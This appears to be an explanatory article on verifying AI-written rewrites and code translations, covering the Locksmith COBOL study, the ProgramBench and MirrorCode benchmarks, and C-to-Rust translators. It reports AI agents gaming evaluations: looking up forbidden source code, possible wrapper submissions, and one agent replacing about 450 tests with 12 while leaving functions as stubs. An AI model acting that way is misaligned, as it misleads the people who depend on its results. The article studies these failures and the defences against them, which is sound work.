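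Each of these tests needs only one compiler, so the method works even when there is no second compiler to compare against. *QEMI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to software for quantum computers, where testing is difficult because it is hard to determine the correct output (the oracle problem).

### When relations help with a rewrite

Metamorphic testing is most useful where the reference cannot provide a good answer, as with the averaging function, where the reference is wrong. A tester can check the relations on the old program before the rewrite begins. If a relation fails, either the old program has a bug or the tester has misunderstood it, and both are worth knowing before an agent copies the behaviour.

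Some reference programs are too slow for many comparisons. Suppose the old invoicing program takes six hours to process a month of orders. The tester can run it a few times, then check metamorphic relations on the faster rewrite thousands of times. For example, dividing the customers between two files should leave every invoice unchanged.

A rewrite may also have features that the reference lacks, such as filtering a list of invoices by date. The reference then has no output to compare, but a test can still check that adding a filter never makes the list longer. Equivalence modulo inputs can similarly test new optimisations in a rewritten compiler or interpreter.

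### Giving the harness to a coding agent

A coding agent can run the test harness itself and repair each fault as it appears, whereas McKeeman and the Csmith team sent their results to human developers. Regehr believes that Claude's C compiler would not have had its 34 translation bugs if its development loop had included Csmith and YARPGen, a similar generator. Nobody has tested this, but both tools find bugs that fixed test suites miss.

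An agent may satisfy a single check in a useless way, so Regehr recommends checks that pull in opposite directions. For example, part of a compiler works out which bits of a result it can know in advance. A routine for this can avoid all mistakes by never claiming to know any bits, or be perfectly precise but often wrong by claiming to know them all. When Regehr gave OpenAI's agent Codex tools that measured both correctness and precision, it produced better routines than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler. The routines were rather long because nothing limited their length.

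A rewrite can be compared with the reference program and also held to a speed requirement. *There's something odd happening in software engineering* describes how an engineer, writing as 0x4d44, used both checks while porting the Opus audio codec from C to Rust. Before Claude began writing the Rust version, the engineer had prepared unit tests, the official test suite, sample recordings for measuring speed, and a fuzzer that compared the Rust version with the C original. The aim was bit-for-bit identical output.

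The port took 24 days and produced 63,000 lines of code in 365 commits. It involved more than 100 hours of fuzzing and more than 24 hours of mutation testing. On average, the Rust version decoded audio 5% faster than the C version and encoded it 2% more slowly. Some less common features were still missing.

A codec suits this method unusually well because it turns one stream of data into another, and when the output must match bit for bit, there is nothing to normalise. The engineer did not say how many inputs the fuzzer tried after the last repair, so we cannot use the 100 hours to calculate an upper limit on how often the outputs differ. The engineer also found the approach less effective where no check was available. While building an emulator for a small computer, Claude proposed several ways to divide the work among processor cores, some of which ran more slowly than a single core. It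 made good progress after the engineer helped choose a design.

### Coverage and the Locksmith study

A harness may report no differences because its tests are weak. Coverage is a partial measure of test strength. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at decision points that the tests exercise, so reaching 100% requires making each condition both true and false. Low coverage is a clear warning because it means much of the program is untested.

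High coverage is much less informative. The averaging function has one statement and no branches, so any single test covers it fully, even one that misses the overflow. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's test suite, line coverage rose only from 75.13% to 75.58%, although Csmith was finding bugs that the suite had missed. Most of these bugs were in code that the suite already executed, but triggering them took different combinations of values and features.

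Old business programs often lack the data needed even for good test coverage. Many are written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. The New York Times moved its home-delivery system, in service since 1979, from COBOL to Java. De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky (2018), in *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered*, reported that testing was the most troublesome part of the project.

*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem at American Express with a method called Locksmith. An ordinary program, not a language model, translates the COBOL into Java. The harness replaces databases and other external systems with stand-ins whose responses it controls. Six search methods then look for inputs and stand-in responses that reach new branches of the code.

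All six methods stopped at about the same level of coverage, so something other than the search was probably blocking the remaining branches. When coverage stalls, an AI agent proposes the same edit to both programs to reach those branches, such as replacing a value read from a database with one that leads to the blocked code. The harness keeps the edit only if it increases coverage and the two programs still behave the same. If their behavior differs, the agent can repair the translator.

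In the largest of the three programs, these edits let the tests reach 135 of the 142 paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code), up from 110. All 166 test cases matched in the end. Agreement on a forced path has limited value because it concerns the edited programs and does not show that any real input can reach that code.

In their follow-up study, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues counted only complete runs from the start of the program. They used a program about eight times as long and built 849 test cases.

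| COBOL program | Lines | Branch outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C, open source | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| CBSTM03A, open source | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| First internal program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |
| Second internal program | 33,429 | 2,973 of 3,806 (78.1%) |

The follow-up study exposed 61 faults in the Java version of the longest program. After repairs, all 849 cases matched. The final comparison took about 12 minutes. The COBOL source is confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

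### Testing the harness with planted faults

Mutation testing measures more directly whether a harness can detect mistakes. The tester plants a small fault in the rewrite and runs the comparison again. If the outputs still match, the harness has missed the fault. Some changes, such as replacing *a* + *b* with *b* + *a*, have no effect on the program's behaviour and do not count. The score is

detected faults / (planted faults − changes with no effect).

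Suppose a tester changes the plus sign in the averaging function to a minus. The inputs 4 and 2 reveal the fault because the result changes from 3 to 1, but 4 and 0 do not, because both versions return 2. If the tester instead makes the function round down rather than toward zero, only inputs with a negative, odd sum will expose the change. A harness that generates only positive numbers would miss it.

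Ferenczi and colleagues planted 450 faults, one at a time, in the Java version of the 33,429-line program. The harness detected 214 of them, or 47.6%. The tests executed the altered code in 379 cases, with these results:

| Planted fault | Executed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted writing of a record | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed condition | 42 | 39 |
| Deleted assignment | 38 | 26 |
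| Changed comparison, such as < to ≤ | 43 | 22 |
| Shifted a field that shares memory with another | 19 | 6 |
| Array position off by one | 37 | 11 |
| Swapped "and" and "or" | 45 | 13 |
| Changed sign of a decimal number | 37 | 6 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 35 | 0 |

The harness caught every deleted write and call in the code it executed but none of the rounding faults. Of the 236 faults it missed, 173 were in code that the tests had executed, so higher coverage alone would have addressed only about a quarter of the misses.

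Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 of the missed faults. Six had no effect on behaviour, and the other 26 could be detected only with input values that no relevant test contained. For example, two common rules for rounding to whole cents give different results only when an amount ends in exactly half a cent. Random amounts rarely do, so the generator has to be written to produce them. The researchers plan to add tests aimed at boundary values.

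Across the 849 cases, the harness also did not compare the contents of 36,362 written records or the details sent with 44,993 calls to outside systems. It included only runs that ended successfully, so it did not test how the programs handle fatal errors. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge that their normalisation may also hide real differences.

The harness can contain faults too. Of the 69 lasting repairs in the follow-up study, 61 were to the Java version and eight were to the COBOL test version, the stand-ins or the code that records results. Changing any of these last three can make a disagreement disappear without improving the rewrite, so one of the researchers reviewed each such repair and accepted it only after every test case had passed its checks on the COBOL side again.

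## Benchmarks in which an agent must reproduce a running program

Ferenczi and colleagues could read the COBOL source, so they could see which branches their tests had missed. An agent that can only run the reference program has to choose which inputs to try without that information. Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents under this restriction. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard built ProgramBench, and Epoch AI built MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both use command-line programs, which people run by typing commands and which mostly produce text and files.

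### How ProgramBench tests a rewrite

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs from GitHub. They range from 212 to 2.7 million lines of code, with a median of 8,635, and nearly all are written in Rust, Go, C or C++. They include the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

For each program, the agent receives the compiled executable, the documentation, and sample files that it would struggle to make itself, such as images and recordings. It can run the executable but not read it, and it has no internet access. It has six hours to write source code, in any language, and a script that builds the new program.

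Another agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the hidden tests, and this agent could read the original program's source code. It ran the original on varied inputs, turned the results into tests, measured which lines of the source the tests executed, and wrote more tests to reach the lines they had missed. About a fifth of the tests came from the programs' own test suites. One test for the database DuckDB loads a table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, queries the names with values above 150, and checks that the output contains "Bob" but not "Alice".

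An agent that writes tests in bulk also writes useless ones, so Yang and colleagues filtered them:

1. An automatic check flagged weak tests, such as those that checked only that the program exited normally or that accepted either of two answers. The agent then had to revise them.
2. Each test ran against the original several times, and the researchers discarded any that the original did not pass every time.
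3. They also discarded any test that a dummy program could pass.

The automatic check reduced the average share of tests that a dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%, and the last step removed the rest. The final collection has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. On average, they execute 79.7% of a program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. Many of the developers' tests are unit tests, which check single functions. On twelve programs whose developers had also written tests of the whole program, the generated tests executed slightly fewer lines than the developers' tests (62.2% compared with 66.1%).

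Ferenczi and colleagues planted faults much subtler than a dummy program, and their harness missed more than half of them. Nobody has reported a similar experiment on the ProgramBench tests, so it is unclear how many small mistakes those tests would miss.

### Scores at the launch and since

Yang and colleagues tried nine models, and none passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52% of the tests on average, including 74% on programs classed as easy and 25% on those classed as hard.

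The zero is partly due to the requirement that a rewrite pass every test. Suppose a rewrite has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.99⁷⁷⁰, or about 0.04%. To have an even chance of passing them all, it would need a 99.91% chance of passing each one.

Real failures come in clusters, because one bug can break many tests. The first program that an agent fully reproduced was cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters, as in the film *The Matrix*. *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026) announced this in May, within a week of the launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reproduced the program twice, in C at one reasoning-effort setting and in Python at a higher one. BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* reports that Opus 4.7 failed 19 tests on the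 same program because of two small bugs, one of which made colour names case-sensitive.

BestHub also reports that GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 26 of the 200 programs, or 13%, compared with 3% for the best model at the launch. The launch scores therefore understate what agents can do now, but they come with the most detailed account of how agents approach the task. Scores for Claude Fable 5 need particular care. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's safeguards routed some requests for the model to a weaker one, Opus 4.8, and that the rate of rerouting on ProgramBench was 100%.

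A program that passed all 770 tests could still differ from the original. By the 3/*n* bound, the rate of differences would be at most about 0.4%, but that limit wouldn't apply to ordinary use, because the agent wrote the tests to reach particular lines of code.

The launch runs also show that agents judge their own progress poorly. Agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, and all of those submissions failed at least one test. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 used a median of only 17 commands per program, including those that wrote code, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands. Taking more steps did not reliably produce better results. The correlation between the number of model calls and the share of tests passed was only 0.27, and Yang and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between models.

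*SpecFirst* (2026) tries to make agents investigate more by adding a separate stage in which they work out a specification of the program's behaviour before writing any code. Unlike rewriting the program directly, this also produces a document that a person could read and correct.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode is smaller, with 25 programs, but has a stricter standard for a match. A rewrite must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages, on every test. Epoch AI took tests from the programs' own suites and from real data, and wrote others with the help of language models. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end. The agent can see the rest and check its work against them at any time, whereas an agent in ProgramBench sees no tests.

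The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, which has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 reimplemented it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best rewrites passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a little-used command for changing dates. The task therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, although Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect and it would easily pass ProgramBench's 95% measure.

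Epoch AI gives agents far more time and money than most benchmarks do. Its leaderboard uses the 15 larger programs, generally with two target languages, Go and the much less commonly used Ada. Each agent has three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) per attempt. In one run under earlier rules with no time limit, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

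The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reported that when MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model still failed on the most complex programs. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the highest score achievable now is probably above 56%.

### Cheating when the internet is available

Yang and colleagues block internet access because agents used it to cheat. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes identified a program from its help text and copied the source code from GitHub. The researchers then tested four models with internet access and a prompt that forbade cheating, including looking up the source or submitting a wrapper (a small program that passes every request to the original).

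Nine judges (three copies each of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed the record of each run. A run counted as cheating if at least five of them found a violation. Sonnet 4.6 was judged to have cheated on 36% of tasks, Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT 5 mini on 1%.

For the three models with high rates, most violations were lookups of source code, and the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. While rewriting handlr, a tool for choosing default applications, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party libraries stored on the machine, which five of the nine judges called cheating. In another run, it read the original project's published reference pages, which four of the nine called cheating. The rates therefore depend on how cheating is defined, but any reasonable definition would include downloading the original program's source code.

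Comparing outputs cannot expose an agent that cheats by wrapping the original program, because the wrapper runs the original and so matches it on every input. Yang and colleagues delete all copies of the original before they test a rewrite, and Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate environment that has never contained the original. A person who orders a rewrite can take the same precaution by recording the old program's outputs and then testing the new program on a machine without the old one.

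The separate environment also keeps the agent away from the scoring, which compares logged text. To test these defences, Epoch AI told an agent to get a high score by cheating, and no attempt succeeded with the current set-up. This test covers only the tricks that the agent tried. Ehrenberg (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that the ProgramBench team later described agents gaming that benchmark even with internet access blocked.

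### What models remember of the original source

Even if an agent has no internet access, the source may have been in its training data, because both benchmarks use open-source programs. Press (2026), who helped to build ProgramBench, replied to this objection in a post on X that near-zero scores at launch show that models have not memorised the answers. This rules out recall of whole programs, but a model that had memorised half of a program could pass many more tests as a result and still score zero on the strict measure.

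Yang and colleagues made verbatim recall less useful by forcing agents to write in a different programming language from the original. The scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 dropped noticeably, those of the three GPT models rose by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. Remembered code was evidently not the main source of the scores, or all of them should have fallen. The experiment can't rule out that a model remembers code in one language and translates it into another. It also suggests that agents choose languages badly, since some did better when they couldn't use their first choice.

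Other researchers have measured the copying directly. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build software from a specification based on a public project. The researchers cut the agent's code and the original into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, here the words and symbols of code, and calculated

containment = |*G*₁₂ ∩ *R*₁₂| / |*G*₁₂|,

where *G*₁₂ is the collection of runs in the generated code and *R*₁₂ the collection in the original. Three Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks each, and Fable 5 reached 98% on one. Eight other models never exceeded 50%, so such a large overlap is unlikely to arise just because two programs do the same job.

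It is less clear that memorized code helps agents pass tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied agents that change existing code and compared each model's pass rate on repositories the model can reproduce almost word for word with its pass rate on the others.

| Model | Memorised repositories | Difference in pass rate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 | −17.6 to +7.9 |
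| Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 | −24.4 to +10.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 | −7.3 to +28.4 |

Every interval includes zero, but the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with a 20-point advantage for Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Recall of the source could also matter more in recreating a program than in changing existing code.

Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Agents reproduced several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so Epoch AI concludes that memory did not dominate the results. It cannot rule out that memory contributed, but it expects the same abilities to carry over to code that a model has never seen. Until a test on private code shows otherwise, it is still reasonable to expect somewhat lower scores on private programs than the published ones.

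An agent that remembers the reference program's source from training may also reproduce its faults on inputs the agent never tried, much as if it had read the files. This weakens an apparent advantage of hiding the source, since an agent that can only run the program should otherwise be less likely to copy its hidden faults.

### Can an agent find behaviour that nobody documented?

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some hidden tests check behaviour that no agent could reasonably discover. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, but the agent that writes the program cannot. An extreme case would be a program that behaves normally until it receives one secret phrase. As a real example, the post cites seqtk, a tool for biological sequences. ProgramBench tests its `hrum` and `kfreq` subcommands, which the post says are missing from the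 documentation given to the agent.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked all 200 tasks and reported no tests that use a flag or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. The audit missed at least one case, unless the two sides mean different things by "documentation". The post names only one of the 200 programs, so it doesn't show that the problem is common.

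The researchers also argue that an agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command as the test. That is true once the agent knows the command, but it may first have to guess it. Five lowercase letters can form 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, names. At a thousand attempts a second, an agent could try them all in 3.3 hours and would find `kfreq`, but it would then have to work out what the command does. Behaviour that depends on a particular combination of values inside a file could take far longer to find. Yang and colleagues do not want to encourage blind guessing, and they describe undocumented features as the one case where discovery is close to impossible.

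Another concern, raised in a comment on the post, was that the tests did not measure correctness at all. The suites contain tests marked as ignored because the original program fails them, including 79 in one suite, about a tenth of its total. But this marking fits the second filter, which removes every test that the original does not pass consistently, and ignored tests cannot lower anyone's score. They do show that an agent with full access to a program's source still often writes tests that the program fails, so a person should run any new test against the original program before using it to judge a rewrite.

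Nobody has measured how human programmers do on ProgramBench, but Yang and colleagues guess that an average task would take a person or a team days, weeks or months. In an interview with Snorkel AI, John Yang recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it appeared. In that earlier benchmark, agents must fix bugs in real projects. GPT-5.5's results show that an agent can fully reproduce at least one ProgramBench program and come close on others. They don't settle the complaint about seqtk, because a rewrite can pass 95% of a program's tests without containing either of the disputed subcommands.

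Critics on the forum suggested several repairs, including:

- giving more weight to tests of important features
- checking whether other software that depends on the program still works with the rewrite
- having a second agent, which can read both programs, search for an input on which they differ.

MirrorCode reduces the problem more simply, by giving the agent visible tests that indicate which parts of the program matter. This makes the benchmark fairer but also easier, because the agent has less to discover.

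The two teams also treat accidental behaviour differently. According to Yang and colleagues, MirrorCode's developers chose the first four programs by hand, looking for ones whose behaviour a human engineer could feasibly reproduce. Yang and colleagues did not select programs this way because they found the line between meaningful and accidental behaviour too subjective. The eighth decimal place may be noise in one program but essential in another that calculates a satellite's path. Yang and colleagues looked for tests that depend on details such as rounding and identified five programs where these could occur, but found none.

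Fairness to the agent matters less to someone who needs a working replacement than it does in a benchmark. If the rewrite lacks `kfreq`, a biologist's scripts that call it will break, whether or not the agent could have known about the command. Someone who has the source can prevent this by extracting the full list of commands and options and giving it to the agent. If the agent must not see the source, that person can use the source to write held-out tests, as ProgramBench does. These tests cover behaviour the agent had no reason to look for, so they are a better check on the rewrite even though they are unfair to the agent.

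### What the scores leave out

Yang and colleagues state that their tests ignore running time, memory and disk use, so a rewrite could pass while running orders of magnitude slower than the original. Agents wrote 36% of their rewrites in Python, and 51% when they had to avoid the original's language. Python usually runs much more slowly than the compiled languages of the originals. MirrorCode sets the agent's target language, but it also doesn't score speed or resource use, only the text that the program prints.

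Security is just as hard to judge from a program's output. ProgramBench includes age, a program that encrypts files. If an agent's version generated predictable secret keys, tests that encrypt and then decrypt a file would still pass, but an attacker who guessed the keys could read the files. Comparing its keys with the original's would not reveal the flaw, because the original's keys are meant to differ from one run to the next.

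Neither benchmark scores maintainability, but Yang and colleagues compared the structure of the 207 rewrites that passed at least 75% of the tests with that of the originals. The median rewrite had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the original. Agents tended to put most of the code in one or a few files and wrote far fewer functions than the originals had.

| Model | Functions, original | Functions, rewrite | Average lines per function, original | Average lines per function, rewrite |
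|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

Shorter code can be easier to maintain, and a program of a thousand lines may not need fifteen files. But some of the difference comes from the change of language, and some from features the agents left out, since these rewrites could fail up to a quarter of the tests. Having programmers modify the rewrites would test directly whether their structure makes them hard to change, but nobody did this.

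Results from Senior SWE-Bench, which asks agents to fix or extend existing software, suggest that passing tests and writing good code are partly separate skills. Ehrenberg reports each model's basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate that also takes design quality into account. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate at 56.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 46.5%, but its tasteful rate was 15.9%, compared with 29.1% for Claude Fable 5.

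## Studies of code translated from one language to another

When a rewrite in a new language loses something, the cause may be the agent or the change of language. Comparing different kinds of translator helps to separate the two. Some translators apply fixed rules, while language models and human programmers restructure the code and make their own mistakes. If all of them lose the same thing, the cause is probably the change of language.

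Most of the evidence comes from translating C into Rust. C lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, estimates that such errors account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems. Wallach manages TRACTOR, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to automate the translation.

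### What a rule-based translator preserves

C2Rust is the most widely used rule-based translator. It parses the C code with the Clang compiler and replaces each construct with a Rust equivalent. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) reports that the result mirrors the original line by line. The Rust code keeps the manual memory management, C library calls and raw pointers, which are memory addresses that the Rust compiler does not check.

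Rust allows a program to follow a raw pointer only in unsafe code, which is exempt from some of the compiler's memory-safety checks. The translated program behaves like the C program but therefore gains little of the protection that makes Rust attractive. It is also hard to read. In an example from *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), a program that prints "Hello World" takes three lines in ordinary Rust and 11 in C2Rust's version. *CRISP & CLEAR*, from Galois, one of the two companies that developed C2Rust, describes such output as "unsafe, unidiomatic, and highly verbose".

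C2Rust preserves behaviour well in small programs. Schesch and Ernst tested it on 123 of them, and every translation passed. It has more trouble with unusual C. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) found that it cannot handle functions defined inside other functions, an extension that GCC accepts but Clang rejects. Its translations also support only one build configuration, even if the C code supports many.

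Preserving behaviour can also be a mistake. In one of Wallach's examples, a C program copies the user's password into an eight-byte buffer, and a nearby flag records whether the password is correct. A long wrong password can overwrite the flag, causing the program to accept it. When asked for safe and simple Rust, Google's Gemini replaced the buffer with a string of any length, which removed the vulnerability. A test harness that gave both programs a long wrong password would report a difference, and a person would have to recognise that the C program was at fault.

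### Early results with language models

*Lost in Translation* (Pan, Ibrahimzada and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of the bugs that language models introduce when they translate code. It used 1,700 code samples in five programming languages. Between 2.1% and 47.3% of the translations were correct, depending on the model. The researchers sorted 1,748 bugs by hand into 15 categories, including wrong data types, faulty reading of input and missing imports. Prompts designed around the symptoms of failed translations improved the results by 5.5% on average.

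Those success rates are out of date. In Schesch and Ernst's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly translated 154 of 210 C programs and libraries (73%) in a single reply, without being able to compile or test its code. The two studies used different programs, so their figures are not directly comparable. Faults in reading input are still common.

### Pass rates for whole programs

DARPA wants its TRACTOR program to produce Rust of "the same quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would produce". MIT Lincoln Laboratory writes the tests. Okhravi and colleagues explain that a translator receives the C code and its build files but not the test inputs or expected outputs. The translation must reproduce the original C program's output, error messages and return code, and a translated library must also leave its data in the same state as the original would.

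Okhravi and colleagues treat the compiled program as the reference where the C standard leaves behaviour undefined, under the rule that "C means what LLVM does". But for now they exclude tests with known undefined behaviour from the automatic score.

The first set of tests contains simple programs. The second adds features that fit Rust's rules less easily, such as memory that one function allocates and another frees. There are also three larger projects: a noise generator for computer graphics, the cryptographic library SPHINCS+, and a modified version of libgit2 with about 100,000 lines of code.

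Six teams are building translators for TRACTOR. Farrukh and colleagues report that the teams' pass rates on the first set averaged 82.2% and ranged from 48.0% to 98.7%. According to Schesch and Ernst, the evaluators found that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct" on libgit2. That team used ACTOR, Schesch and Ernst's own system.

ACTOR gives an ordinary coding agent two prompts. The first asks for a translation and tells the agent to reproduce any bugs in the C code. The second asks the agent to test the Rust version against the original and repair any differences. Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with three agent products and compared it with other translators on 338 cases. Of these, 128 are configurations of SPHINCS+, so it makes sense to count them separately:

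| Translator | Other cases passed (of 210) | SPHINCS+ configurations passed (of 128) | Unsafe share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 197 | 128 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 203 | 116 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex | 200 | 44 | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 0 | 70% |
| C2SaferRust (a model rewrites C2Rust's output) | 154 | 0 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, single reply | 154 | 0 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single reply | 156 | 0 | 15% |

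ACTOR's best version passed 325 of 338 cases, and C2Rust passed 204, but ACTOR's entire lead comes from the 128 configurations of SPHINCS+. C2Rust failed all of them because SPHINCS+ declares a function called `randombytes` in two files with different return types, and C2Rust copied both declarations. ACTOR resolved the conflict. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust did slightly better than any version of ACTOR.

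Testing against the original also helped ACTOR most on SPHINCS+. With Kiro, the second prompt raised the number of correct SPHINCS+ configurations from 36 to 128, but added only three passes among the other 210 cases. A cryptographic library is easy to check this way because almost any mistake changes the whole output.

### How the tests affect the score

CRUST-Bench, another benchmark, contains 100 C repositories that average 924 lines, each with a Rust interface that the translation must fit. Schesch and Ernst used 87 of them, and none of C2Rust's translations compiled. Farrukh and colleagues tried C2Rust on 24 of the larger repositories in their own set-up, and five translations passed. C2Rust therefore scored 97%, 21% or 0%, depending on the programs and how the researchers tested the translations.

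Farrukh and colleagues' own system, ORBIT, passed on 22 of the 24 programs. The programs have a median length of 1,354 lines, which is large for this field. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) notes that most repositories in existing benchmarks of this kind have fewer than 1,000 lines.

The tests used to check a translation can also be wrong. CRUST-Bench uses Rust tests adapted by hand from the original C tests. Schesch and Ernst found errors in 13 of its 100 test suites and excluded those repositories. ACTOR's translations passed 56 of the remaining 87 test suites when it had no access to the tests, and 82 when it did.

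Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 repositories that accounted for the difference. In 21 of them, the tests required a result that the C program never produces. For example, one C library prints a line break after each entry, but the Rust test requires the text without it. Only the other five had real translation errors. Running each test's inputs through the original program would have exposed most of the test errors, as it did for the tests in ProgramBench.

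A translation can also pass its tests with code missing. Farrukh and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3-Coder a single prompt to translate LTRE, a 1,212-line C program. The result compiled and passed its tests, but seven functions were missing and six were only placeholders. The agent had also replaced about 450 test cases with 12. The agent caused the missing code, since a rule-based translator works through every function or stops with an error. ORBIT prevents such omissions by listing every C function, assigning each to a Rust function, and checking that the agent has written that Rust function.

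### Defects that the translators' own checks missed

Researchers who build a translator usually measure its success with their own check. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 systems that use language models and found published, runnable C code and Rust translations for 11 of them. Hassnain ran both versions on newly generated inputs and compared all their outputs.

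A difference counted only if the C program's behaviour was well defined on that input. To check this, Hassnain ran the C code with tools that detect memory errors and undefined behaviour, and required the same result from two compilers and at several optimisation levels.

All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the checks had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the defect.

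Some checks did much less than they appeared to. VERT, which combines random testing with bounded checking, accepted 48 faulty translations. One calculates *n*² instead of *n*(2*n* − 1), so for *n* = 3 it returns 9 where the C program returns 15. The bounded check ran the Rust function on the number 12 and the reference on 0 or 1, and it never reached the line that compares the results. The released command for random testing only replayed saved inputs, and nearly all the programs had no saved inputs.

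In another system, SACTOR, a test printed a failure message but returned the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code.

Hassnain tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36. Of those 36, 26 had passed the hidden TRACTOR tests, and 14 of the 26 differed from the original programs only in how they read numbers.

These counts are probably too low, because the new tests miss some faults. When Hassnain planted faults in correct translations, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. An AI assistant grouped and classified the differences, which could have introduced errors, but Hassnain checked the Rust code to confirm the cause of each counted defect.

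A fairly simple remedy for these failures is to report results on inputs that the repair process has not used, and to test the check itself on translations known to be wrong. Of the 25 systems that ran test inputs while repairing their translations, only six reported results on unused inputs. Only *Heimdall* tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

### Unsafe code, readability and speed

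The share of unsafe code depends heavily on the task. With the same agent, it was 50% in ACTOR's TRACTOR translations but 1% in its CRUST-Bench translations. TRACTOR requires a translated library to work as a direct replacement for the C library, so the translated library must accept C's raw pointers. CRUST-Bench requires a Rust interface, so the agent can use safe types throughout.

Farrukh and colleagues also found that a model can remove most unsafe code when it is allowed to change the interface. On CRUST-Bench, unsafe lines made up an average of 69.6% of C2Rust's output and about 0.1% of ORBIT's. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) reports similar reductions for a tool called Rustine. In one project, Rustine left no unsafe lines where C2Rust left 1,008, but in another it left 112 where C2SaferRust left 84.

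A low share of unsafe code does not guarantee that a translation is safe. In one function, C2SaferRust removed the unsafe label but kept an operation that reads memory at whatever address the caller supplies. Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, note that this hides the danger, because the compiler no longer requires callers to acknowledge it. Okhravi and colleagues describe a TRACTOR team whose system wrote a safe version of a function alongside an unsafe one that did all the work and never called the safe version.

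Tadesse and colleagues compared four Rust versions of seven small programs from the GNU core utilities, a standard set of commands for Linux. Three came from automatic translators and the fourth from uutils, a project to rewrite the utilities by hand.

| Version | Lines in all seven programs | Lines in `pwd` |
|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 65,117 | 5,859 |
| C2SaferRust | 62,443 | 5,733 |
| TranslationGym (a model translates directly from C) | 23,390 | 1,879 |
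| uutils, written by people | 10,465 | 163 |

The `pwd` command prints the name of the current folder, so 163 lines is a more reasonable length than 5,859. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to uutils if the line counts leave out code that the uutils programs share in a separate package.

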